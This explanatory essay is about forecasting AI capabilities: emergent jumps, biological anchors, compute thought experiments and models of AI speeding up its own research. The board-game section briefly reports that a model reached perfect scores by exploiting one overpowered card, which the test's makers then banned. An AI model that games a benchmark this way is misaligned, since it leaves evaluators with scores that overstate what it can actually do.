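The error rate falls steadily, but the completion rate rises from almost zero to more than a third in three generations. On a test of 100 such tasks, the model with a 16% error rate would almost certainly score zero, and the next model would have about a one in five chance of scoring zero. A forecaster could have predicted the rise from the error rate per step, but not from the test scores alone.

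This explains the jump, but the jump matters just as much to users. An employer who needs the whole task done gets little from a model that completes 1.5% of attempts and a lot from one that completes 61%. Forecasters should look for a measure that changes before the final score does. Wei and colleagues had found one for six of the tasks with jumps. Prediction error on the correct answers was already falling in models that scored no better than chance, though they couldn't tell from it at what scale the scores would start to rise.

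### What later work added

Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on two broad exams, using two continuous measures: the Brier score and the probability given to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after prediction error on the training text fell below a certain level. Prediction error is therefore a better measure for forecasters to watch than compute, although they learn where the threshold is only after a model has crossed it.

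*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models that started from different random values acquired the same ability abruptly, but at different points in training. Larger models acquired it earlier and more often. The bottleneck was learning an attention pattern, which determines which parts of the text the model uses when it processes a token. When researchers copied the learned pattern into an earlier snapshot of the model, the ability appeared sooner.

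If large models behave the same way, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because each training run has a sudden jump but the share of runs that have made the jump rises smoothly with scale. The smooth average is less reassuring for a laboratory that trains its flagship model only once, since it doesn't show whether that particular run will have made the jump.

Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the apparent new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, many of the jumps would share a cause, and an improvement in in-context learning could produce several at once.

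### More of the same can become something different

In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on how sharp the jumps are. He starts from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that increases in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour. For example, uranium produces a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together. The change can also be gradual, as when people in larger communities began to specialise in different work.

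He finds the same pattern in the history of AI. Warren Weaver proposed translating by statistics in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. Such models need a lot of text, so the idea was impractical until storage got cheaper. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 by 1990.

Steinhardt thinks forecasts shouldn't rely on trends alone, because breaks in trends are themselves a recurring pattern. He dates his four main examples to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and expects breaks to become more frequent. Four examples are weak evidence for that, and he concedes that he was probably somewhat biased toward recent events when choosing them.

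In his series *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt recommends supplementing what we know from existing systems and from humans with thought experiments, which reason from first principles about how a much more capable system would behave. He gives current systems about twice as much weight as thought experiments. He thinks the opposite ratio is defensible, but a five-to-one ratio in either direction is not. He also expects well-chosen experiments on today's models to reveal a lot about future ones.

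His general argument doesn't show which abilities to expect. To work that out, someone writing a scenario has to ask what prevents models from doing a particular task, and whether more compute or a known method would remove the obstacle.

### Mathematics as a test

In its September 2025 report, Epoch AI had no trend to extend for the task "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem", on which models had shown little improvement with scale. Within 15 months of the report, AI systems had settled two famous problems.

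The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4.

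In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the proof constructs spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

#### What could forecasters have known?

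Extrapolation worked fairly well where there was a trend. In its report, Epoch AI projected that models could solve benchmarks like FrontierMath as early as 2027, and Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier in September 2026. For new theorems, Epoch AI had to rely on judgement, and thought it plausible that AI would prove substantive results on its own before 2030. That was correct, but the forecast gave no reason to expect this in 2026 rather than 2029, or to expect famous problems to be solved so soon.

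Reasoning from first principles could have added something. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a proof, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of a proof and 5,000 give more than 99%. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 5,000 attempts give only 0.5%. A benchmark that allowed one attempt per problem would almost always show a score of zero in both cases, so it would miss the difference.

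In September 2025, forecasters already knew that proofs were checkable and that reinforcement learning worked well on checkable problems. They could have listed research mathematics as an area where a jump was likely, but they couldn't have predicted when it would happen, because nobody knew q for an unsolved problem. The argument also looks more convincing now that the proofs exist than it would have then.

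#### How much of it was compute?

Growth in the largest training runs explains little of the jump. Astra used about 1.9 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest known model when Epoch AI published its report. The report found that competition mathematics scores rose 19 points per tenfold increase in compute, so 1.9 times the compute would add about five points. The internal model that disproved the Poincaré conjecture may have used more compute than Astra, and searching for a proof also uses compute, possibly a great deal.

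New training methods probably mattered more for the timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures and attributed the speedup to reasoning models. OpenAI says Astra came from work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

But the methods also depended on compute. Epoch AI noted in its 2025 report that many researchers had predicted the need for a better way to use inference compute, but reinforcement learning provided one only after models had become large enough for it to work. The report also described such breakthroughs as inherently hard to predict. Extrapolating training compute would not have predicted when the mathematical results would arrive, though better methods alone don't explain why those methods hadn't worked on smaller models.

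### Easy tasks that models still fail

One success in thousands of attempts is enough for a mathematical proof, but most everyday work requires consistency. A system that handles invoices, for example, has to get nearly all of them right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured performance by both standards in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their exam has 136 families of four similar questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a family only if at least three of four people answered its original question correctly.

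Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Over 16 attempts at each family of questions, four per question, they were certain to get at least one right, but their chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 85.8%. Small differences between models grew under this stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

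The 50-step example left out that a model's errors can be concentrated on a few questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it gets a few questions wrong almost every time, so trying again doesn't help with them.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Longer reasoning did little to help. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, raising reasoning effort from low to high improved consistency by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Anyone building a scenario with more inference compute shouldn't assume every ability benefits equally.

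People and models found different questions hard. On the candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%). Models showed the reverse order, with 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. How hard people find tasks is therefore a poor guide to the order in which models will learn them.

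Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the exam can't measure how often users run into such errors. The weakness is also shrinking quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 was consistently right on 31% of the visual families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 62%.

### A flat line that didn't last

Learning from experience also seemed to lag until recently. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), leading models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, up to 30 times. The models could take notes between games, but their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives an expert reached.

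Poor tactics explained much of this. In the game, "fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and random play took 3.5. As a result, the expert got about 15 rounds a day and the models got fewer than eight. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest score a player can reach.

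The results changed within three months. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best human player had used the same card. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now score above the median human on average.

Part of the improvement comes from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. The July result may also have understated what models could do. Generality Labs, which audited the test, thought the setup for taking notes and summarising past play held the models back.

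The software around a model can change a result as much as a new model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. Training compute was the same in both cases, so a chart of scores against training compute couldn't have shown the difference.

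### Giving each ability its own forecast

These results make a single "level of intelligence" a poor basis for a scenario. By human standards, a system that can settle a famous conjecture should be able to count mugs. An author who generalizes from its success with the conjecture will expect some abilities too early, while one who generalizes from its failure to count mugs will expect others too late.

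Averaging scores across abilities causes a similar problem. Suppose a job requires five abilities, and a failure in any of them ruins the result. An uneven system succeeds 99% of the time on four of them and 20% on the fifth, while an even system succeeds 83% of the time on all five. Both average about 83%, but if failures are independent, the uneven system completes 0.99⁴ × 0.2, or 19%, of jobs and the even one completes 0.83⁵, or 39%. If a person takes over the weak part and always gets it right, the uneven system and the person together complete 96%.

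Scenario writers can avoid the problem by listing the abilities that each step needs. For each one, they can note whether a trend exists, whether software can check the result, and whether one success is enough or every attempt has to work. To take over AI research, for instance, AI needs to write code, design experiments and judge which results matter. Programming has a measured trend and many automatic checks, both of which are much scarcer for judgement.

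Forecasting each ability separately also shows where the next jump could come from. If the uneven system's weak ability improved from 20% to 99%, the system's average score would rise from 83% to 99%, while the share of jobs it could complete without help would rise from 19% to 95%.

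## What could be built with a fixed, very large amount of compute?

Forecasters usually choose a technology, such as an AI that can do any office job, and estimate how much compute it would take. They can also start with an amount of compute and ask what engineers would do with it. Choosing the technology first assumes that it is a sensible use of the compute, but someone with enough compute to copy a human brain might find a way to get the same work done with less, or build something better with the same amount. These alternatives are easier to notice when forecasters start with the amount of compute.

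The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), which describes a world in which computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and connections to match. GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, each took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so in this scenario their developers would have had about 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo estimated a 90% chance that someone would then have built transformative AI by the end of 2020, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

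### Five ways to spend 10³⁵ FLOP

Kokotajlo's first project is a game-playing AI the size of a human brain. AlphaStar has about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a honeybee. A version 10⁷ times larger would need at most 10²³ × 10⁷ = 10³⁰ FLOP to learn StarCraft, provided it needed no more practice than AlphaStar did. Teaching it all 30,000 games in the Steam store would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or about a third of the budget. Kokotajlo hoped that it would learn general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones. With the remaining compute, it could learn to predict text, pictures and video.

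The second is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, which learns from 10¹⁷ tokens of text, sound and video. By the usual rule, training takes 6 × 10¹⁷ × 10¹⁷ = 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Users then write a library of functions for it, such as splitting a question into parts or searching the web, and combine these into "bureaucracies" in which copies of the model pass work to one another. Kokotajlo would run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copy the best ones with variations, and repeat this for 50,000 generations:

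50,000 × 50,000 × 10⁸ × 6 × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP

This exceeds the whole budget. A commenter pointed out that running a model takes only two operations per parameter, not six, which lowers the total to 5 × 10³⁴ and the compute for the whole project to 1.1 × 10³⁵. But the calculation also assumes only one token per call. If a call takes 1,000 tokens, the budget covers a thousandth as many calls.

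The third project simulates evolution in a virtual world. Evolution took an estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the simulation would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution was. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the resources needed to maintain big brains, and breeding directly for intelligence, for instance with machines that give animals food when they solve puzzles.

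The fourth is automated engineering. An evolutionary search program designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft, and a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's conventionally designed pair. With a trillion times more compute, engineers could simulate each design in a million times more detail and test 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations.

The last project simulates brains. A detailed model of a neuron takes 1.2 million operations per second, so a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁵ (rounded up) per year. Nobody can scan a brain well enough to copy it, so Kokotajlo would fill in the missing details at random and search for settings that make the simulated brain learn. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, with each brain running for a year.

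### What would the projects produce?

One reviewer objected that these descriptions list each project's inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. GPT-3's training compute would have been enough for a smaller contest between bureaucracies, with about 1,600 generations of 1,600 competitors making 100,000 calls each. Nobody knows what that contest would have achieved, so we can't say what 50,000 generations would add. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more fully that the projects would be transformative, but he had hoped critics would explain why particular designs would fail.

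The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applied the brain-simulation plan to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time. Yet as far as he knew, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually. An aerospace engineer saw a similar problem with automated engineering. For example, engineers have too little experimental data on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and a more detailed simulation can't make up for the missing measurements.

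Data would also limit the language model. The 10¹⁷ tokens it would need are five times the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of all the usable text, images and video in 2030.

Kokotajlo later listed ways the compute budget might not be enough. He saw a 20% chance that the scaling laws would level off within the next six orders of magnitude, which would probably ruin the first two projects but not the others. He gave 10% to the possibility that transformative work requires training on very long tasks, which would need more compute than even this budget provides. He gave another 5% to unknown obstacles, such as an essential ingredient of intelligence that even simulated evolution would fail to produce. Together, these possibilities lowered his answer from 90% to 80%.

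His confidence depends on there being five projects. He thought even the simulated brains, the least promising project, had a better than even chance. If each of the five had an independent 50% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But the projects share assumptions, and most rely on scale or blind search to find what researchers don't know how to design. If there is a 30% chance that this approach can't produce transformative AI at 10³⁵ FLOP, the probability that at least one of the projects relying on it succeeds can't exceed 70%, however many there are.

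### Biological anchors

Kokotajlo wrote his thought experiment in response to *Draft report on AI timelines*, which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published in 2020. The report starts from the technology, a transformative model, and estimates how much compute it would take to train one with 2020 methods and when a developer could afford it. Cotra defined a transformative model as one that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every 2.5 years instead of every 25. She described the report's numbers as "very much in flux".

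Nobody had trained a model like that, so Cotra used the human brain as her reference point. As she explained in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she started with an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly one per synapse, since synapses fire about once a second. A transformative model could be a little less capable than a person, which might reduce the number of operations needed by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be a few hundred times less efficient than nature's, so she settled on a model that performs about ten times as many operations per second as the brain.

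She used six "anchors" to estimate the compute needed to train such a model from the compute needed to run it. Each anchor is a guess about what training has to accomplish. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists each anchor's median and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
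| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our ancestry | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
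| None of these | More than all the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to a median of 10²⁸ because machines are usually less efficient than nature and models have always needed more training than people. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as nematode worms, and that all of them together performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that adds up to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

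The three horizon anchors describe a network of about the brain's size that learns the way today's networks do. They differ in how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

Cotra's median estimates imply roughly 10¹⁴ training samples. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, training would take 3 × 10³¹ FLOP if each sample lasts 30 seconds, 3 × 10³⁴ if it lasts eight hours, and 3 × 10³⁷ if it lasts a year. The genome anchor has far fewer parameters to learn, but feedback comes only after years, as it does in evolution.

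Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was "the most subjective and fraught part". She gave less weight to the cheapest possibilities, partly because someone would probably have built a transformative model already if it cost only a few million dollars. Weighting all the possibilities equally gave a similar median.

### From a price to a date

Cotra assumed that from 2025 on, the largest training budgets would double every two years until they reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Over ten years, these trends multiply the compute a developer can afford, in 2020 terms, by about 32 × 16 × 16, or 8,000. Once budgets reach the cap, the factor falls to about 250 per decade. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution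 of compute requirements below what a developer can afford that year. Under these assumptions, the chance is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

The median requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP, so Cotra's model gives 50% as the answer to Kokotajlo's question, where he said 90%. To turn this difference into years, suppose he is right about the total below 10³⁵ but the shape of the distribution there stays the same. Then, for every year before developers can afford 10³⁵ FLOP:

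new probability = old probability × (answer / 50%)

An answer of 80% multiplies the early probabilities by 1.6, so the new median is the year in which Cotra's model gave 31%, or 28% if the answer is 90%. Kokotajlo read her spreadsheet as reaching 30% a little after 2040, so both answers move the median earlier by ten years or slightly more. He worked out the 80% case and considered the shift conservative, because this calculation makes the probability drop abruptly at 10³⁵.

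### An upper bound from scaling laws

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) criticised the anchors as hard to test because they make no predictions about AI below human level. Their alternative, the "direct approach", starts from the scaling law. It assumes that if experts can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as that expert.

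Each token that a model writes gives a judge a little evidence about its origin. For an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token, the average evidence per token is the reducible error, L − E. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln(9), or about 2.2, units of evidence. Human judges miss most of the clues and need more text by some factor s. So, roughly:

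tokens needed to spot the model = 2.2 × s / (L − E)

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses staff guesses for the unknowns. It puts s at about 53 and requires a transformative model to escape detection for 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. At 21,000 tokens, the geometric mean of that range, reducible error has to fall to 2.2 × 53 / 21,000, or 0.0056. That takes about 10³⁴ FLOP with the original Chinchilla constants and about 10³² with the constants from a corrected fit of the same formula, a more than hundredfold difference.

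These figures are upper bounds, because a model can be good at a task without imitating people, as when a Go program wins with moves that no human would play. Epoch AI allowed for this by moving the estimates two-sevenths of the way back to 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale, so 10³⁴ becomes about 3 × 10³¹. It also reduced the probability of low compute requirements, since runs of 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Combined with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the adjusted estimates gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance of it by 2030. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these dates as its authors' overall view. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gave his own estimate, centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude.

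Readers of Barnett's blog post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, objected that the scaling law describes web text, not science, that a paper reports experiments, which a model can't carry out by predicting text, and that an important paper contains something no earlier text does. Barnett accepted much of this. He said the method was mainly about when models could reason reliably over long texts, and that large economic effects might not follow immediately. He thought it would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but still expected it to do better than the anchors.

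This method's main advantage is that researchers can improve it by experiment. They could measure s by timing how quickly trained people spot a model's writing, and they could check the method on chess or Go, where researchers know how much compute programs needed. No comparable experiment would show whether training has to repeat the work of evolution.

### The trouble with brains and worms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, rejected the anchors altogether and expected AI sooner, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) sides with him. Averaging several estimates reduces error if each one is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but not if the estimates are unrelated to it. Nematodes account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and it's hard to see what their numbers have to do with the difficulty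 of designing a mind.

Alexander (2026) replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so the middle anchors alone give a similar forecast. Errors in the nematode estimate therefore matter little, but the forecast then depends on the size of the brain and the length of each training task, both of which are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

The adjustment for poor human design is weak too. Cotra based it on comparisons between human and natural designs, such as dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves. A reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* noted that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore provide little evidence about the machine learning of 2020, which the adjustment was supposed to measure.

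The evolution anchor may also be too low to serve as an upper limit. It includes only the operations of nervous systems, but a simulation would also have to compute the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's virtual world has the same problem.

Cotra acknowledged that a lack of data and training environments could hold developers back even after they could afford the compute. One reviewer of her draft argued that the framework can handle this, because a forecaster who expects a data shortage can raise the compute requirement. That gives a later date, but it attributes the delay to compute, even though more chips can't supply missing measurements of the real world.

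The essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but defends it as a way to set rough limits. On that reading, the anchors helped to show in 2020 that transformative AI was plausible within a few decades, but they offer much less support for predicting 2052 rather than 2035.

### The old estimates in 2026

The anchors and Kokotajlo's budget are stated in terms of 2020 methods, so a current model's compute has to be converted to its 2020 equivalent before comparing them. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year since 2020, its 2020 equivalent is 9.4 × 10²⁶ × 3⁶, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This figure is only illustrative, and it is very sensitive to the assumed rate.

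| Assumed yearly gain from methods | Astra's compute in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Anchors whose medians it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
| 10-fold | 9 × 10³² | Lifetime and short horizon |

Using the threefold figure, Astra had about two million times GPT-3's compute in 2020 terms. That increase took six years and covers just over half the orders of magnitude in Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase.

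Alexander reports that Cotra's model and a later one based on it assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her assumptions about spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200%. She based the 30% estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and had said that she spent the least time on it.

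At 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, developers would have reached 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2031, the year by which Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI. The lack of transformative AI at Astra's level therefore fits her distribution well. It barely counts against Kokotajlo's either, since his answer of 90% raises that 10% only to 18%. It counts more against anyone who expected a smaller increase to be enough. Joe Carlsmith, who produced the brain estimate that Cotra used, gave a 25% chance that six more orders of magnitude would be enough and a 65% chance that twelve would. If six were not enough, the chance that twelve would be falls to (65 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 53%.

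This update uses only the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived and ignores what current models can do. They have settled famous conjectures and can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, which looks more like progress toward transformative AI than a dead end. But the anchors don't include predictions of what a model with 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ FLOP should be able to do, so these abilities can't confirm or refute them. The abilities also don't show that 2020 methods would have produced Astra with 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reasoning models depend on training techniques that developers didn't have in 2020, and extra compute may not be able to replace some of them.

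Current models give some evidence about how long a lesson needs to be. Cotra's horizon is the time a model acts in training before it gets feedback. Language models get most of their training from predicting one token at a time, with some reinforcement learning on longer problems, yet they can work for hours. This suggests that long tasks don't always require long lessons, which favours the anchors that require less compute. Alexander thinks current models have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because they can do tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. But his argument relies on the length of the tasks models can do after training, which is different from Cotra's horizon. In the threefold illustration, Astra is also still more than a hundred times below the short-horizon median.

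Developers have come closest to building the second of Kokotajlo's five projects. Their agents use tools, write notes to themselves and pass parts of a task to other copies of the model. Developers have done this with about a hundred-millionth of the compute he imagined, though with better methods.

Reaching 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms would take another 5.2 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and methods keep improving threefold a year, that would take about six years, until 2032. Cotra's distribution of compute requirements would then put the median date for transformative AI 20 years earlier than her model did. The gap between the 50% and 90% points of her distribution would also matter less, because growth that took ten years under her assumptions would take only three to five.

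## What changes if AI speeds up its own research?

The 2032 date for reaching 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms assumes that methods keep improving threefold a year. Human researchers set that pace, and many of them now use AI for much of their work. If stronger models speed up research, methods improve faster and the next models arrive sooner. The growth rate then depends on how capable AI already is, so forecasters can no longer extrapolate from a single measured rate.

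The feedback loop may also fade, because researchers use up the easy ideas and can't test new ones without chips. Whether it does depends on a few quantities, and published estimates of them differ enough to support either outcome.

### Adding AI labour to the equation

In Whitfill and colleagues' model of the time horizon, only experimental compute improves algorithms. To bring in researchers, replace it with research effort, R, which combines labour (L) and experimental compute (E):

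dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

R = L^w × E^(1−w)

As before, A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The weight w is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%.

While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose AI can do everything a researcher does. L is then the number of AI researchers that a company's chips can run. If better algorithms make each copy cheaper to run, L grows in proportion to A. With a fixed stock of chips, the equation becomes

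growth of A ∝ A^(wλ − β)

If wλ is larger than β, progress accelerates even though nobody adds a chip, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If wλ is smaller, progress slows down. The condition for acceleration is easier to use in the form

w × r > 1

where r = λ/β is the return to research effort, or the number of times algorithms eventually double when effort doubles once.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5. If research needed only labour (w = 1), each doubling of A would take 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years, so growth would speed up until it hit some physical limit. But if research also needs experiments, and w is therefore 0.55, each doubling takes 5% longer than the last with the same r, so growth slows down.

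If w × r is below 1, the feedback loop still speeds up algorithmic progress as long as companies keep buying chips. The growth rate of algorithms settles at 1/(1 − w × r) times what it would be if labour grew only as fast as the chips. If w × r is 0.5, the growth rate is permanently twice as high.

### How far can labour replace chips?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts w at about 0.55, while METR uses a range of 0.12 to 0.35 in a simple forecasting model. Another estimate uses the economic result that, in a competitive market, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Leading laboratories seem to spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and the rest on labour, which would make w about a third. A hundred times the research labour with unchanged compute multiplies effort by 13 at Greenblatt's weight, by 4.6 at a weight of a third, and by 1.7 at the bottom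 of METR's range.

A constant weight also implies that enough researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. If labour and compute are closer to complements, like left and right shoes, extra researchers stop helping at some point. Spending data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 support opposite conclusions, depending on how compute is measured. Labour and compute look like good substitutes when the measure is raw compute, but like strict complements when it is the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a company has the compute to run. The data are too patchy and involve too much guesswork to show which measure is right.

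The difference depends on how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small runs, better algorithms also reduce the compute those runs require. Experimental compute then effectively grows with A, and the condition for an explosion relaxes to r > 1. If researchers have to test new methods in models of the latest size, each experiment requires more compute as models grow.

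OpenAI's growth since late 2022 gives a rough estimate of r. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With w at a third, these rates imply that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the same period, r is just under 1 and w × r is 0.32. The table repeats the calculation for Greenblatt's weight and for algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess.

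| Weight on labour (w) | w × r if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | w × r if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.20 |

Only one of the four combinations gives an explosion with a fixed number of chips. But OpenAI also borrows ideas from universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, and including them would raise r. If much of the measured progress came from better data, r could be lower. Given these inputs, I wouldn't be very confident that r is above 1 or below it.

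### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Tom Davidson built the first detailed model of this loop in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He started from Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI and assumed that easier tasks would need less. In his model, as AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and software and attracts more investment. Both raise effective compute, which lets AI automate further tasks. Using the model, his median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

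The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, applies the same idea inside a single leading company. It has 33 parameters and passes through several stages. At the Automated Coder stage, a leading lab would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until then, AI speeds up research mainly by writing code. After that, the main driver is research taste, or skill at choosing what to try. A later stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Next comes an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and then superintelligence.

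The first date depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimates this in three ways:

- Time horizon: choose the task length that corresponds to an Automated Coder and extend METR's trend to it.
- Coding uplift: estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers today and how quickly that speed-up is growing, and let the model work out when AI can do all the coding.
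- Revenue: fit a curve relating the leading company's revenue to AI capability, then guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

The time horizon is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to when an Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does. The date depends even more on how the time horizon curve bends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* notes that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

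Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow from the recent tenfold a year, and assumes five- to sevenfold instead.

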